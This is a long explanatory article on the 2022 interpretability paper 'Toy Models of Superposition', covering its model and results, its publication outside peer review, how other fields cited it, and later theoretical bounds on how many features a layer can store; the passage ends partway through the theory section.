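# The reception of "Toy Models of Superposition" outside interpretability research

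## What did the 2022 toy models show?

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "this picture contains a floppy ear". In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic and from Harvard trained very small networks on made-up data. They showed that superposition occurs in these networks, under what conditions it occurs, and what shapes it takes. They wrote mainly for interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes by examining its insides. Theoretical computer scientists, physicists and neuroscientists have since used the model for their own purposes, and much of their work with it depends on details of the setup.

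### The puzzle

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. On any given input, each neuron takes a value called its activation. A layer with m neurons therefore produces m numbers, which together specify a point in an m-dimensional space called the layer's activation space.

Interpretability would be much easier if each neuron stood for one feature, as some do. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle, and one that responds to dog heads from any side. It also describes a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several apparently unrelated features, in this case cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimized to excite this neuron show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it is not responding to some subtle quality that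 cats and cars share. The problem compounds from layer to layer, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Olah and colleagues guessed that networks spread features across many neurons to fit in more features, and were already calling this superposition. Elhage and colleagues knew of no unambiguous demonstration that this happens, and set out to give one.

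The guess only makes sense if a feature can live somewhere other than on a single neuron. The linear representation hypothesis supplies the place: it is the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Each feature i has a feature direction Wᵢ, and the layer's activation vector h is a sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength xᵢ of its feature on the current input:

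h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

A neuron devoted to one feature is the special case where the feature's direction runs along that neuron's axis. The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models use for words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The hypothesis covers only the step from feature strengths to activations, so the features themselves may be complicated functions of the input, such as whether a text is in French.

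Now suppose the number of features, n, is larger than m. At most m directions can be mutually perpendicular in m dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. Reading one feature by projecting h onto its direction then also picks up a bit of the others, an error called interference.

Two facts make the interference between features tolerable. First, the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m, the number of dimensions, as mathematicians had long known. Second, features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input, so they rarely interfere with each other. For example, most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King, and most patches of a photograph contain no dog's head.

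### The model

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so Elhage and colleagues invented the features and trained a network to store them. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero most of the time; with some probability p it is active and takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network must squeeze the n numbers into m dimensions and then rebuild them:

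h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns, and its columns are the feature directions. Multiplying by W compresses the features into h, the crowded layer under study. Multiplying by Wᵀ, the same table with its rows and columns swapped, projects h onto each feature direction to get a first estimate of each feature. The bias b adds a fixed number to each estimate. A positive bias supplies the average value of a feature the network doesn't store, as a best guess, while a slightly negative bias removes small amounts of interference from the estimate of a stored feature. Finally, the ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

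Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write the reading of a single feature in a form that separates what the network needs from what gets in its way:

x'ᵢ = ReLU( ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

The term with xᵢ is the signal. The sum over the other features is the interference, and each feature j in it contributes in proportion to Wᵢ·Wⱼ, the overlap between its direction and feature i's.

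Training adjusts W and b to minimize an importance-weighted squared error:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ sets how heavily the loss weights errors on feature i. It reflects the fact that some features matter more than others in real tasks. A floppy-ear detector, for example, is very useful in a network that must tell dog breeds apart. Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear version of the model, identical except that it lacks the ReLU, and nearly all the interesting results come from the difference between the two.

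### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, n = 2 and m = 1, can be worked out by hand. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) do so in their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, using features that are either on (1) or off (0). The two features have opposite directions, W = [1, −1], so the single stored number is h = x₁ − x₂. The ReLU readout estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other.

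| Active features | Share of inputs | Stored number h | ReLU readout | Best linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 98.01% | 0 | (0, 0) | (0.01, 0.01) |
| first only | 0.99% | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.51, −0.49) |
| second only | 0.99% | −1 | (0, 1) | (−0.49, 0.51) |
| both | 0.01% | 0 | (0, 0) | (0.01, 0.01) |

The ReLU readout fails only when both features are active at once. That happens on 0.01% of inputs, or about 0.5% of the inputs on which anything is active. The readout accounts for 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, where p is the probability that a feature is active. This is about 99% here and approaches 100% as the features get rarer.

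A linear readout accounts for exactly half of the variance, however rare the features are. To estimate the first feature correctly, the readout should rise from 0 to 1 as h goes from 0 to 1, and stay at 0 as h goes from 0 to −1. A straight line cannot do both. The best compromise has slope one half and is wrong by about a half whenever either feature is active, so the error and the variance shrink together as the features become rarer. A ReLU can meet both requirements because it is flat below zero and rises in a straight line above it. Shi and colleagues conclude that a linear probe (a linear readout that researchers train to test whether a layer contains some piece of information) can score badly on a feature that the layer stores almost perfectly.

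If the network stored only the first feature and always reported the second as absent, its expected squared error would be p, or 0.01. The shared code gets both features wrong on a fraction p² of inputs, for an error of 2p², or 0.0002, which is fifty times smaller. Sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. However, an input with both features on produces the same h as an empty one, so no decoder can tell them apart.

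The same reasoning carries over to larger models. For the linear twin, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result about linear networks and find that the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The left-hand sum gets smaller as the network stores more features at full length. The right-hand sum charges for every overlap, whatever its sign, and the charge is always high enough that storing more than m features never pays. To see what the ReLU changes, sort the inputs by k, the number of features active at once. If features are rare enough, nearly every input that contains anything has k = 1, and on a fully active feature the charge for overlap becomes

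Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

Negative overlaps are no longer penalized, and a slightly negative bias removes the penalty for small positive overlaps too. So the arrangement with the lowest loss has feature directions pointing away from one another. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The model recovers any single active feature exactly, at any strength, but all three at equal strength cancel to zero.

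### What training produced

Training did find such arrangements, although none of this guarantees that it would. With 20 features of steadily declining importance and 5 dimensions, the linear model always stored the 5 most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU network did the same when features were dense, meaning active all the time. As Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser, the network began to store extra features in antipodal pairs like the [1, −1] above, starting with the less important ones. At high sparsity, every feature was in superposition. A version with 80 features and 20 dimensions showed a similar pattern.

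The clearest example is a model with five features and two dimensions. When the features are dense, the model represents two of them in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it represents four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

The changes between arrangements are abrupt. Elhage and colleagues went back to two features in one dimension, varied the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature, and trained ten networks at each setting. The second feature disappeared, shared the dimension or took it over. They call the jumps phase changes, by analogy with water and ice. Each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the best arrangement switches where two curves cross. In a comment published with the paper, however, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this smallest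 case exactly, with the bias left out, and found an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues had missed, in which both features point the same way. McGrath also found that one of the apparent jumps is actually gradual.

Then there is the geometry, which is the strangest part of the paper. The authors gave a network 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature got:

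Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator counts how many features share its direction. Each member of an antipodal pair gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The values can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but they clustered at 3/4 (a tetrahedron, with four features in three dimensions), 2/3 (a triangle), 1/2 (an antipodal pair), 2/5 (a pentagon) and 3/8 (a square antiprism, with eight features in three dimensions).

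Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, an old puzzle about how charges that repel one another settle on a sphere. The network faces a similar problem, because keeping interference low amounts to keeping points on a sphere apart. The shapes stay small, even in 30 dimensions, because the network divides its space into perpendicular blocks, and features in different blocks do not interfere.

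Elhage and colleagues thought some of this "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it was partly peculiar to their model. They seem to have been right, because the clean shapes come from features that are interchangeable and independent, and real features are neither. When they made features occur together, the network gave those features perpendicular directions if there were enough dimensions, placed them side by side if there were not, and at worst merged them into one. Prieto and colleagues later trained the same kind of network to store which of 10,000 words occur in passages of Wikipedia text. With few dimensions, or with a training penalty on large weights, related words clustered and the months of the year formed a ring. Interference between related words could even help, since the presence of "December" is decent evidence for "Christmas". The finding that related features can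 share dimensions therefore seems much more robust than the polytopes, which belong to the special case of independent features.

### Computing in superposition

So far the network only stores things and gives them back. A layer in a real network also has to compute. To test this, Elhage and colleagues allowed feature values to be negative and trained a network to output the absolute value of each one. They put a ReLU on the hidden layer and let the input weights W₁ and the output weights W₂ differ:

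h = ReLU(W₁x), y' = ReLU(W₂h + b)

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a network with 40 neurons trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were dense, each neuron responded to a single feature. When each feature was active on 10% of inputs, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, meaning they responded to more than one feature. At 0.1%, all the neurons were highly polysemantic, and the network still computed useful approximations for more features than it had neurons.

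"Toy Models of Superposition" describes one way the model limits interference between two features that share a neuron. The neuron receives the features with weights 2 and −1/2 and sends its output to them with weights 1/2 and 2. If the first feature equals 1, the neuron's value is 2, so it contributes the correct 1 to the first output and an incorrect 4 to the second. If the second feature equals −1, the neuron contributes the correct 1 to the second output and only 1/4 to the first. Almost all the interference is therefore in the second output. Another neuron makes that output strongly negative whenever the first feature would disturb it, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

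The absolute value experiment in "Toy Models of Superposition" shows that some computation in superposition is possible, but not how much. The loss is not a usable measure of the gain, because making features sparser changes the task, and losses on different tasks are not comparable. The paper also leaves open whether absolute value is typical of the computations that networks perform.

### Superposition is not the same as polysemantic neurons

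Polysemanticity and superposition are easy to confuse, and much of the later argument depends on distinguishing them. If two neurons each represent one feature and the feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features and is therefore polysemantic. The features are still not in superposition, because their directions remain perpendicular, so they don't interfere and a linear readout recovers both perfectly. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that every neuron in a layer can help represent every input even when the layer has no more features than dimensions. The older phrase "distributed representation" covers both this situation and superposition, and Olah (2023) wrote an informal note, *Distributed Representations*, to distinguish them.

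The main toy model does not really have neurons, because any rotation of its hidden layer, with W adjusted to match, leaves WᵀW and every output unchanged. Individual neurons are meaningful only when something singles out their axes, such as a ReLU applied to each one. The absolute-value network applies a ReLU to each hidden neuron, and superposition does force its neurons to become polysemantic.

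Prieto and colleagues define superposition by directions and recovery, without mentioning neurons. A set of features is in superposition if every feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set and a single decoder can recover every feature up to a small error. Without the recovery condition, any network that scrambled its features irrecoverably would qualify. Shi and colleagues use the same definition and add a count of recoverable features per dimension, since a set can meet both conditions without having more features than dimensions.

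### What the authors claimed about real networks

Superposition is real in the toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues were confident of this. In a later revision of the text, they call the sparse features the "ground truth" of the model, as opposed to a convenient way of describing it. They were justified in this because they had made the features themselves, whereas nobody has a list of the true features of a language model.

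"Toy Models of Superposition" hypothesized that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks" in which every feature would have its own neuron. The paper supported this with existing observations. Real networks have polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer as monosemantic ones. In InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers, where features are more specific and presumably rarer, which fits the toy model's link between sparsity and superposition. Neurons in the early layers of language models are extremely polysemantic, which also fits if those neurons detect rare meanings of particular words.

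This is fairly weak evidence. "Toy Models of Superposition" was written with these facts already known and with the aim of explaining polysemantic neurons. The rotation example also shows that such neurons can arise without superposition.

The linear representation hypothesis, which "Toy Models of Superposition" assumes, faced a harder test in a language model trained on moves in the board game Othello. The researchers who trained it, including Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of "Toy Models of Superposition", could recover the state of the board from its activations, but only with a nonlinear probe, which counted against the hypothesis. Chris Olah, another co-author, suggested that the model might be using a different set of features. In a comment added to the online version of "Toy Models of Superposition", Neel Nanda reported that a linear probe works well once it looks for "my color" and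 "the opponent's color" instead of black and white. This was a success for the hypothesis, but it doesn't show whether the Othello model represents more features than it has dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition would probably carry over to real networks, along with the mixture of neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several, and perhaps a link to adversarial examples (inputs with small malicious changes that fool a network). They were much less sure about the polytopes and the sudden jumps between arrangements that they had seen during training. Whether the results carried over mattered to them because they hoped one day to show that a network would never deceive its users, and they thought the most promising approach was to list every feature in it. If superposition is common, examining neurons one at a time will not produce that list,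 and researchers have to find the feature directions another way, for which they later used sparse autoencoders.

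## How did a report without peer review enter academic citation?

No journal or conference refereed "Toy Models of Superposition" before it came out. Elhage and colleagues published it on 14 September 2022 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website that Anthropic's interpretability team runs for its own research. They also supplied a bibliography entry that lists "Transformer Circuits Thread" as the journal, so the paper looks much like a journal article in a reference list.

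### A website that replaced a journal

The Thread grew out of Distill, an online journal that published machine learning articles with interactive diagrams. Olah and colleagues described their cat-and-car neuron there in the Circuits thread, a series that ran from March 2020 to April 2021. Distill planned the series as short articles interspersed with "critical commentary by experts in adjacent fields". Some of the researchers then moved to Anthropic, and Distill went on hiatus in July 2021. Anthropic opened its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that December. The team explained on the site that it would previously have submitted such work to Distill, but was now making a website instead, as the researcher David Ha had done for other projects.

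Chris Olah, the corresponding author of the toy models paper, helped draft the statement announcing Distill's hiatus, so the paper was self-published partly out of conviction. Distill (2018) described the journal's main service as "legitimizing non-traditional research artifacts", but its editors had given up on this by 2021. They now thought that open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and that a journal's name did not sway conservative ones (Distill, 2021). They expected self-publication to suit most papers, because authors who ask colleagues for comments have every reason to move quickly and the colleagues try to help, whereas official referees are overworked and gain nothing from speed.

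The editors granted that journal review can catch results that don't reproduce, filter out papers not worth reading and make rival groups answer each other's criticism. But they doubted that it does these things well, and pointed out that the readers of a typical paper are the same few people who would referee it. This defense doesn't suit "Toy Models of Superposition" well, because so many of its readers came from other fields. A physicist reading an interpretability paper can't easily tell how specialists regard it, so a referee's approval is more useful to the physicist than to a specialist.

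The move also made publication somewhat less independent. Distill brought in outside acting editors when its own editors had ties to the authors, and the editors valued having a place to publish that wasn't anyone's "home turf". The Thread is Anthropic's own venue. It also publishes rough notes alongside finished papers. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), for example, the Anthropic team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Readers can't tell from a citation that gives only the Thread's name whether the article is a finished paper or a rough note.

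### Comments in place of referees

Elhage and colleagues kept Distill's practice of inviting outside researchers to comment and printing the comments below the paper, several with replies. Six of the comments report replications. The authors say the replicators wrote their own code from the description in an early draft.

| Commenters | Affiliation | What they reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Kshitij Sachan | Redwood Research | Basic results, phase diagrams, main plot of the geometry |
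| Tom McGrath | DeepMind | Basic results, phase diagrams |
| Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing | OpenAI | Basic results, fractions of a dimension per feature, sudden jumps in training |
| Spencer Becker-Kahn | Future of Humanity Institute | Some basic results, plots consistent with the geometry and training results |
| Marius Hobbhahn | University of Tübingen | Basic results, experiments with a ReLU on each hidden neuron |
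| Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer | Independent, MIRI and Anthropic | "Several" results, not specified |

The comments describe more checking than most refereed papers get, since referees seldom rerun an experiment. The checking is uneven, though, and none of the comments mentions reproducing the absolute-value network or the evidence on adversarial examples, two of the results that mattered most to people in other fields.

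Some commenters added results of their own. Sachan found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. Fred Zhang, a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, explained something that Elhage and colleagues had only observed: when a network packs its features efficiently, the fractions of a dimension Dᵢ add up to roughly m, the width of the layer. In the pentagon, for instance, five features with 2/5 of a dimension each make 2. Zhang compared Dᵢ with the leverage score, a standard quantity in numerical linear algebra:

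τᵢ = max over unit vectors u of (Wᵢ·u)² / Σⱼ (Wⱼ·u)²

The leverage score τᵢ is the largest share that feature i can have of the total squared overlap along any direction u. When u points along Wᵢ, this share is Dᵢ, so Dᵢ cannot exceed τᵢ. If the feature directions are spread evenly, the total is the same for every u, so the share is largest when u points along Wᵢ, and Dᵢ equals τᵢ. The sum of the Dᵢ then follows from the textbook fact that leverage scores add up to the rank of W, which is m unless the network leaves a dimension unused.

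The comments were a weak substitute for peer review because the authors chose the commenters from people with whom they had already discussed the results. Most of the commenters worked on AI safety or interpretability, and one, Schiefer, was an author of the paper. None of them could delay publication or require another experiment. Replication shows that the plots are real, but not whether the small network resembles a language model at all. A skeptical referee would probably have asked about that, as some conference reviewers later did with papers that built on this work.

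### How the paper traveled

A week after its publication, "Toy Models of Superposition" was also posted on arXiv, the preprint server where machine learning researchers post most of their work. This was unusual in "mechanistic" interpretability, the movement that grew up around Olah's work. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field's two communities, reports that until mid-2023 researchers in the movement mostly shared results on blogs, in chat groups, at invitation-only workshops and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Some argued against publishing because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous AI.

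Readers also discussed "Toy Models of Superposition" on a forum, starting about a week after its release. One suggested that a large network would hardly need the neat shapes, because in hundreds of dimensions even random directions are nearly perpendicular. Another disliked the word "superposition", since the paper's use of it has little to do with its meaning in physics, and proposed "holography".

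It helped that the experiments took little compute. Elhage and colleagues released a notebook that reproduces some of the main figures on a single GPU, so a graduate student could start training toy models the same day. The team also had academic connections. Martin Wattenberg was at Harvard, and another co-author, Roger Grosse, was a professor at the University of Toronto. Before publication, the team had asked Alex Dimakis, Piotr Indyk and Dan Yamins how the results might relate to their fields. Indyk helped prove the compressed sensing bound that the paper's appendix applies to the toy model.

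Teachers started using the paper early. Students on a machine learning course at Cambridge made a poster about it in the 2022–23 academic year. The physicist and neuroscientist Surya Ganguli puts it first in the unit on sparse autoencoders in the reading list for Stanford University's *Applied Physics 293 Explainable AI*.

The arXiv copy probably mattered less than one would think. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. It appeared on the Thread in May 2024 but reached arXiv only in May 2026. Saphra and Wiegreffe were already citing it in October 2024, and Ganguli's list links to Anthropic's website for it but to arXiv for the toy models. Distill's editors seem to have been right that academics who want to read such work will read it wherever it is. The arXiv copy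 made the toy models easier to find and to cite conventionally, but academics could cite a well-known report without one.

### Who counts as outside interpretability?

None of this shows that anyone outside interpretability took up the paper. Judging that requires a rule for who counts as outside, based on a citing paper's research question, where it appeared and its authors' field.

Saphra and Wiegreffe faced a similar problem when they wanted to separate the mechanistic movement from the older community that studied language models at computational linguistics conferences. They sorted papers by the lead authors' networks and background, regardless of method. That works for a history of two communities but gives odd results for the reception of an idea, because a physicist who trains sparse autoencoders would count as an outsider while doing the same work as insiders.

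A paper is outside interpretability if its main question would be worth asking even if nobody wanted to know what goes on inside a particular network. The venue and the authors' field settle doubtful cases and also show how independent the interest was.

In the easy cases, researchers cited the report while asking questions that did not depend on it. Adler and Shavit, two computer scientists, asked in 2024 how wide a network must be to compute with features in superposition. In a 2025 paper that won an award at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Liu and colleagues asked why larger models have lower loss.

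Other cases are harder:

- Gorton and Lewis (2025) connect superposition with adversarial examples. Their question is an outside one, since people want robust classifiers whether or not they can interpret them. But Saphra and Wiegreffe list earlier work by Gorton among the follow-ups to Anthropic's sparse autoencoders. The paper counts as an outside use of the toy models, though it is weak evidence that outsiders found them by themselves.
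- Zhang's comment came from a theorist, but it answers a question about the paper's own measure, at the authors' invitation, on their website. That is an outsider helping with inside work.
- Jermyn had been a research fellow in computational astrophysics. By 2022 Jermyn was working on AI alignment and interpretability, and was later among the authors of *Scaling Monosemanticity*. A former field is not enough to make someone an outsider.
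- Shi and colleagues work at universities in Cambridge and Sydney, and review a good deal of pure theory. Their survey is still mainly about recovering and reading features, so it is academic work inside interpretability.
- Ganguli's course belongs to an applied physics department, but its subject is explaining networks, so it falls inside as well.

The older language-model researchers in Saphra and Wiegreffe's account also count as insiders here because they studied the same subject as the mechanistic movement, though they were not part of it.

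### Three ways of citing the toy models

There is no verified citation count for the paper that specifies a database and date. Any count would be hard to interpret because databases may count the web page and the arXiv copy separately, and because a citation can mean very different things.

Some papers cite "Toy Models of Superposition" only in a sentence of background or motivation. Saphra and Wiegreffe, for example, mention it once in passing to illustrate the mechanistic community's interest in polysemantic neurons. Their sentence would still be true if none of the experiments in "Toy Models of Superposition" had replicated.

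In a second kind of citation, researchers borrow the concept. Templeton and colleagues refer readers to the toy models paper for an introduction to the linear representation hypothesis and superposition, but work entirely with a real language model. Adler and Shavit prove theorems about superposition without needing the trained networks. For this kind of use, the idea must be clear enough to build on, but gradient descent, the usual training method, need not really arrange five features in a pentagon.

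In the third kind of citation, researchers reuse the model itself. Prieto and colleagues replaced the made-up features with words from Wikipedia, Redwood Research used a slightly different toy model that they could partly solve by hand, and Liu and colleagues adapted the model to study scaling. Anyone who does this has to get the network to work, so they have a good chance of finding errors in the original. For a paper without referees, these citations are the best evidence about its quality. They are also the best evidence about its reception, since a physicist who changes the training setup has clearly read more than the abstract.

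### How academics label it

Academics have not settled on a name for this sort of publication. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the articles in Distill's Circuits thread blog posts, although Distill was a journal, and their bibliography lists a later Anthropic paper as a "Transformer Circuits Thread Blogpost". Elhage and colleagues call their own work a paper.

By 2026, survey authors were distinguishing institutional reports from other publications in their methods. Shi and colleagues searched a preprint server, an archive of computational linguistics papers and an online collection of interpretability reports. They list "institutional research reports" as a category alongside journal papers, conference papers and preprints, and make a point of naming the authors or title in the text when they cite results from such reports. They attribute the additive model of features to "the report by Elhage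 et al." In a table of estimates of how much sparse autoencoders fail to explain, they mark one entry as refereed and the other three, including the one from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, as institutional reports.

Other surveys differ in how they handle work without peer review. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) includes technical reports if they contain tools or empirical analysis, and excludes editorials and non-technical position papers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) colors the representative citations in its overview of methods orange for formally published work and green for work without peer review. It also has an appendix on levels of evidence for citations.

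The surveys include the reports and label them. This seems sensible, but the label doesn't separate work that anyone can check from work that almost nobody can. The toy models need only synthetic data and one GPU. Templeton and colleagues studied a proprietary model, did not disclose its size and left the units off some plots. Shi and colleagues point out that, for several reports, outsiders can read the methods but can't repeat the measurements without access to the model. A referee couldn't have repeated them either, but could have pushed for more detail.

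### What skipping review cost

Academics' most common complaint about the mechanistic community was that its members ignored earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe collect social media posts in which language researchers say newcomers "reinvent" or "rediscover" known tools. The older community had held its own popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, and many of its members did not know about the forums where the newcomers posted. If the two groups had shared peer reviewers, they would have had to read each other's work sooner.

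"Toy Models of Superposition" is a mild case of this. Elhage and colleagues discuss compressed sensing, sparse coding, disentanglement (the attempt to train models whose dimensions match meaningful factors) and neuroscience at some length. They trace superposition in artificial networks back to work by Arora and colleagues on words with several meanings. They thank two people for pointing out related work they had overlooked, and other readers sent in more after publication. Elhage and colleagues added a list of these connections but admitted that they did not understand the work well enough to review it in detail. Referees from the right fields might have caught the omissions earlier, though it is far from certain that an editor would have picked referees from all of those fields.

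Publishing without peer review allowed "Toy Models of Superposition" to appear quickly, run to any length, include interactive diagrams and be improved after publication. Redwood Research added an update when its own paper came out, and Neel Nanda's comment on the Othello model reports an experiment done after the toy models first appeared. But a citation to the web page doesn't show which version the citing author read.

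On balance, "Toy Models of Superposition" lost less by skipping peer review than most papers would, because its results were so easy to replicate that other people did so without an editor asking. But it lacked an early, independent judgment of how far those results apply to real networks. Some of the people involved have since published peer-reviewed work on related questions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), whose authors include Wattenberg and McGrath, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* after open review.

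## What did theoretical computer scientists prove from the toy model?

Theorists mostly took the idea of superposition from "Toy Models of Superposition" rather than studying its trained networks. They asked how wide a layer must be to store n features, and how wide it must be to compute n new ones. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but the number it can compute grows, under fairly general conditions, no faster than the square of the width.

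### The mathematics that already existed

Most of the mathematics of storage is much older than the toy model. In 1984 William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved that one can map a set of points into far fewer dimensions while roughly preserving the distances between them. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, gives the consequence for superposition. For any tolerance ε, a space of m dimensions has room for at least e^(cε²m) directions, where c is a constant, with no two overlapping by more than ε.

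Several features may be active at once, so a decoder has to recover them from their sum, and having room for all the directions doesn't guarantee that it can. Compressed sensing deals with this problem. In 2006 Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others proved that about k log(n/k) linear measurements are enough to recover a signal of n numbers if at most k of them are nonzero. The first step of the toy model, h = Wx, takes m such measurements of x.

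Compressed sensing assumes that the decoder knows the directions, while sparse coding tries to find them from data. Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed in 1996 that learning to describe patches of natural images as sums of a few elements produces elements that resemble the edges that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Sanjeev Arora, a theoretical computer scientist at Princeton, and colleagues applied the method to word embeddings in 2018 and found that the vector of a word with several meanings is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its senses. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) recounts Arora and colleagues' example of "tie", whose main components lie close to words for clothing and to words for competition records.

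Elhage and colleagues credited this earlier work. They added a network that learns such a code through ordinary training. In compressed sensing, a person designs the measurements and a computer solves an optimization problem for every signal, whereas in the toy model, training determines W and a single ReLU layer decodes. Their absolute-value network also computed in superposition, which the classical theorems don't cover.

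### Storing features and reading them back

"Toy Models of Superposition" treats it as an advantage of linear representations that they make features "linearly accessible" to the next layer. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, pointed out that this runs two claims together. The three are computer scientists at Cornell, and they circulated the work as a preprint. Linear representation is only the claim that h = Wx. Linear access is the further claim that every feature i has a probe vector vᵢ with

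|vᵢ·h − xᵢ| < ε

for every allowed input. They allow any x with at most k nonzero entries, each between −1 and 1. So a single bad combination of k features is enough to break the guarantee.

If the decoder can be nonlinear, compressed sensing already gives the required width, which is of order k log(n/k). The standard decoder considers all the inputs that would have produced h and picks the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute value. It has to run a new search for every input, which a single neuron in the next layer cannot do. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues proved that a width of order k² log n is enough, and that every design needs a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(n/k).

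For a million features with 10 active at once, the nonlinear decoder needs a width of about 115, using natural logarithms and ignoring constants. For linear probes, a width of about 1,400 is sufficient, and the lower bound is about 500. These figures are too rough to use as engineering estimates, since the constants in the proof raise the 1,400 to about 22,000 at a tolerance of one half. How the widths grow is more informative. Going from a million features to a trillion only doubles the 1,400, but doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples it.

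The upper bound comes from choosing each entry of W at random from +1/√m and −1/√m, which gives every feature direction length 1. The overlap between two directions is then an average of m random signs, and the chance that its size exceeds μ is at most 2e^(−mμ²/2). There are about n²/2 pairs of directions, so once m is above 4 log(n)/μ² there is some chance that no overlap exceeds μ, and a suitable W must exist. Each feature can then be read by projecting h onto its direction. At most k other features interfere, each by at most μ, so the error is at most kμ. Setting μ = ε/k gives a width of 4k² log(n)/ε². The width grows with k² because the overlaps can be no larger than ε/k, and halving them takes four times the width.

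The lower bound is harder to prove because the proof has to rule out every W and every set of probes. The responses vᵢ·Wⱼ of all probes to all features form a table with n rows and n columns. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each probe has to respond to its own feature. The rank of the table is at most m, because everything passes through m dimensions. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that a low-rank table with ones on its diagonal must have a large entry somewhere else. Garg and colleagues apply this to every group of about n/(4k) features. If the layer is too narrow, each such group contains a pair in which one feature changes the other's probe reading by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem from graph theory then implies that there are enough such pairs for some probe to respond this strongly to at least 2k wrong features. At least k of these shift its reading in the same direction.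 When exactly those k features are on, the probe's reading is wrong by more than ε, since its own feature is off.

An easier proof, showing only that crowded feature directions must overlap, would fail because a probe need not point along its own feature's direction. To read "cat" without interference from "happy", the cat probe only has to be perpendicular to the happy direction, however much the two feature directions overlap. In an extreme case, Garg and colleagues start with nearly perpendicular directions, then add one long vector to every feature direction and a second long vector to every probe. All the features then point almost the same way, and the probes still work. This can't happen if features and probes must both have length close to 1. The overlaps that Elhage and colleagues measured between feature directions do limit reading in their model, partly because the model uses the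 same W to write and to read.

For features that are simply on or off, Garg and colleagues prove that the toy model's ReLU and bias don't lower the order of the required width. Neither can reverse the ranking of two readings, so if no threshold separates "on" from "off" before they are applied, none will afterwards. Averaged over random inputs, a ReLU recovers the features in the antipodal pair [1, −1] far better than a linear probe does. By the Cornell standard, however, the ReLU also fails, because of the rare inputs with both features on.

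### Most inputs are not the worst case

Training minimizes an average loss, so a guarantee that covers every input may be far stricter than a network needs. Ivanitskiy and colleagues, mathematicians at four US institutions, worked out how much stricter. Of the theorists, they stayed closest to the 2022 paper, because their theorems concern its network, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), though with weights they chose instead of trained ones. They use on/off features and require only that the output be positive for exactly the features that are on.

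If the network must be right for every set of k active features, then k can grow only about as fast as √m. If features switch on independently at random, k can grow to the order of m/log n and the network will still be right with high probability, as long as W spreads the directions evenly.

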